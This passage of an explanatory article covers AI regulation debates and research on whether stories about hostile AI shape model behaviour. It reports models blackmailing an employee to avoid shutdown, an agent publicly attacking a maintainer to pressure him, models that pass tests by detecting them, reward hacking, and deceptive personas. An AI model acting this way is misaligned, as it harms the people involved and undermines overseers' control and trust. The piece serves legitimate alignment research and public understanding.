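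Unlike a permanent ban, the short wait gives people time to find out what a new model does while they can still decide not to rely on it. This helps only if the tests can reveal a serious problem, and a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested might pass them. In that case, the power to block training would matter more than the delay.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, but a large company can usually afford to comply more easily than a new competitor can. The Reverend Mother's warning in *Dune* gives some reason to share this concern, because rules that made AI safer could also leave it in fewer hands. That is a reason to examine who writes the rules and who can enter the market under them, but it does not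 show that the tests are unnecessary.

American voters also seem to prefer rules to a purge, at least in the AI Policy Institute's poll. In June 2026, 65 per cent wanted compulsory government review of the most capable models, and 22 per cent wanted voluntary review. The institute favours regulation and chose the questions, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The most revealing result was on local bans of data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and the nearest thing to a machine that people could physically destroy. At first, 57 per cent of voters supported a ban. When the poll offered safety standards as an alternative, support fell to 38 per cent, and only 6 per cent wanted to allow data centres with no rules for AI.

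## Do stories about hostile AI make AI models behave worse?

Stories about hostile machines might also affect AI directly, because developers train language models on text that includes them. Experiments have shown that writing about AI can change how a model behaves, although the effects often faded with further training. None has shown that *The Terminator* or any other published story made a released model more dangerous.

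Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that AI models behave badly partly because their training text describes AI behaving badly. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set it out in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. The hypothesis builds on the older idea that a language model works by playing characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) credits that idea to several writers from 2022 onwards.

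### How a story could shape an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. To predict what a character in a novel will do, the model has to represent some of what that character knows and wants. Marks and colleagues compare the pretrained model to an author who can write many characters, including real people, invented people and the AIs of science fiction.

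The developer then sets up a dialogue between a user and an AI assistant, and the model writes the assistant's lines. Further training, called post-training, refines the assistant's character by reinforcing helpful and honest answers. But this training cannot cover every situation. In an unfamiliar one, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, some of which comes from stories with AI villains.

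Marks and colleagues give an example in which someone wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, stopping partway through a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and nothing in Claude's post-training would plausibly have made it want to make them. This suggests that the model's idea of an AI with a secret goal comes from such writing. It doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal, because the unfinished sentence already mentioned one.

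A description can also affect behaviour without giving the model an example to copy. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues recount, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. A plot summary in which an AI resists being switched off might affect a model in the same way.

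Turner became suspicious because many kinds of misbehaviour in real models closely match what people had predicted online. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he offers three explanations. The predictions may have been right, researchers may be finding only what they look for, or the predictions may have caused the behaviour. The first is quite plausible for self-preservation. An AI cannot finish a task after someone switches it off, so training could produce self-preservation and a novelist could independently predict it. Turner thought the third mechanism was probably real but called the problem "pretty hypothetical".

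### Changing what a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. It compared four models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than the leading models, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

One model was trained on ordinary web text. A second was trained on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, including villains such as HAL 9000, with 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text replaced. The other two were trained on ordinary text with about 1 per cent AI-written documents added, in which AIs face a high-stakes choice. The AIs behave badly in one model's added documents and well in the other's. These documents imitated research papers, news articles, lectures, textbooks, science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

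The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each with a good option and a bad one. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model must design its own successor. It can give the successor the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers left the other situations out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to them. The table shows how often each model picked the bad option. The last column is for models that had been through post-training and had instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless.

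| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. The bad examples raised the rate by only six points, and made no difference on questions they did not cover. After post-training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because early exposure makes bad behaviour easier to correct later. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the rate rose to at least 67 per cent, and was still above 40 per cent after post-training.

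A model that guessed would pick the bad option half the time, so the 45 per cent for ordinary text is less alarming than it looks. The model trained on ordinary text also favoured whichever option came first most strongly. Because the researchers tried both orders, this would pull its score towards 50 per cent and may explain some of the gap between it and the filtered model.

Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting. Anthropic describes a real incident in which a volunteer at a software project rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The models in the experiment were too small to carry out a plan like that, so Tice and colleagues could measure only which options the models were inclined to choose.

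### Documents and novels

The added documents were short and direct, and they mostly described what an AI did and why. In a novel, such passages are scattered among scenery, plot and other characters. Tice and colleagues also tried texts closer to real fiction, but only ones with well-behaved AIs. They rewrote out-of-copyright books, for example giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful and loyal AI companion, and used nearly 29,000 new stories about a virtuous being identified by an invented word. Both worked much less well than the direct documents.

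In an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers called the new stories beautiful but thought they contained too little information about how an AI should behave. A reader suspected that the main documents had worked largely because they were so similar to the test questions. If a large collection of stories about kind AIs has little effect, stories about murderous AIs may not have much effect either, but the experiment did not test this.

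### Anthropic's stories about good AI

In a 2025 test with a fictional scenario, a model works through a company's emails, which reveal that an employee called Kyle is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4, sometimes tried to blackmail him, a failure Anthropic had to explain.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the misbehaviour mainly to gaps in post-training. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, so the model had little to draw on when it could take actions itself. The researchers think it treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI to behave, an expectation it had most likely learned from science fiction. This explanation fits a related test, in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario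 was called Claude than when it had another name.

In a public statement quoted by Dataconomy, Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Such text includes much more than fiction. Transformer reports that Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had read transcripts from Anthropic's own research on deception. Anthropic had to take extra steps to stop it.

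To change the model's expectations, Kutasov and colleagues had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. The stories were clearly fictional and not about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced bad behaviour in the tests. Training on a much larger collection of positive stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

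Another set of about 12,000 stories showed characters setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, with narration explaining what they thought and felt. Adding these to the other documents reduced bad behaviour further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3, whereas fiction had done little for Tice and colleagues' much smaller models. Kutasov and colleagues believe the stories' focus on psychological health was important, but they are not certain and accept that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have been enough.

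None of this proves that science fiction caused the blackmail. Proving it would require training a second Claude without the hostile stories and comparing the two. Good stories could improve a model's behaviour whatever had made it bad, and so could material other than fiction. Training Claude on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas cut its average rate of bad behaviour on three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent.

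Anthropic found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning meant to make the model less harmful. Tice's group objects in *Announcing Geodesic Research* that Anthropic did not test later training that pushes a model toward worse behavior, and that it published too little detail for others to repeat the work.

### Does later training matter more?

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI repeated part of Tice and colleagues' experiment on a model about the size of its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason through problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, without any safety training.

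On the original questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, but by less than in Tice and colleagues' experiment. In more realistic chats, and in tasks where the model acted as an agent, there was no consistent difference between the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs. In the chats, both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. One possible reason is that even a document about a villain draws attention to the difference between good and bad behaviour. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and more documents might have had a larger effect.

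In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that a small amount of later training can undo what a model has learned from documents. They trained a model to choose ships for trading runs, first on 190 million tokens about following a fair-minded charter instead of maximising profit, then on 8,192 examples in which both aims led to the same choice. When the aims conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, that fell to 13 per cent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

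This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by giving it good stories to read. But if a few examples can override good influences, they may also override bad ones, which would make old films less worrying.

Rewards can also produce bad behaviour on their own, as when agents cheat because cheating earns a higher score. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their stories would prevent this. But rewards and fiction may also work together. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which a model trained to write insecure computer code began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. They suggest that training made the assistant more like the kind of character who would sabotage someone's code. When researchers asked for insecure code in the instructions, the wider change disappeared, because writing it no longer implied malice. Anthropic's *Persona selection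 model* compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

That character can also come from stories about people. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short ones. In 100 of them, a helpful person who has just been insulted starts giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model did the same in 16 per cent of its chats with rude users, and never with polite ones. In other experiments, models picked up more from characters who resembled an AI assistant, for example by being helpful instead of dismissive. If this also applies to AI characters in published fiction, the courteous humanoids of "With Folded Hands" could be a worse influence than the Terminator. But the researchers note that their stories have no clear plot and are not meant to resemble ordinary fiction.

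### Filter them, label them or write better ones?

Developers could remove text about hostile AI from the training data. Tice and colleagues' filter reduced bad answers and barely affected the model's general abilities, but adding examples of AI behaving well worked better, even with the hostile material left in. Filters can also miss facts that are harmless on their own but harmful in combination. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in summer 2026, the researcher Owain Evans described a model that began to identify as Adolf Hitler after being trained on preferences that matched his, such as a favourite soup and composer.

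A thorough filter would also remove useful warnings. A model that had never read about AI deception would be a poor adviser on AI law and little help to researchers trying to detect deception. It might also be worse at recognising its own cheating. Many of Tice and colleagues' examples of good behaviour show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, which is hard to write without describing the harm.

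Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in Transformer's article for a narrower filter: developers should remove discussions of the security measures they use against misbehaving AI. A hostile model would then have to work out how to get around those measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people could catch. Such a filter could leave nearly all science fiction alone, since stories like Skynet's contain no usable account of a real company's monitoring.

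With labels, developers could keep the warnings and teach the model how to treat them. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested documents about AIs that behave badly only in a special mode, identified by an invented word. According to Edward James Young, one of the researchers, training a 120-billion-parameter model on such documents made its bad behaviour depend on that mode too. The drawback is that the model then has a mode for behaving badly, which developers must prevent anyone else from switching on.

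The remaining option is to add better stories. Anthropic describes HAL 9000 and the Terminator as "concerning baggage" for an AI and wants developers to create new role models. The *AI 2027* team has suggested giving models a million stories about AIs that cooperate with people. Developers can generate these stories themselves and choose when in training to use them, so novelists would not have to change what they write. One more novel about a murderous computer would be a tiny part of a model's training data, and it might still give its readers something worth thinking about.
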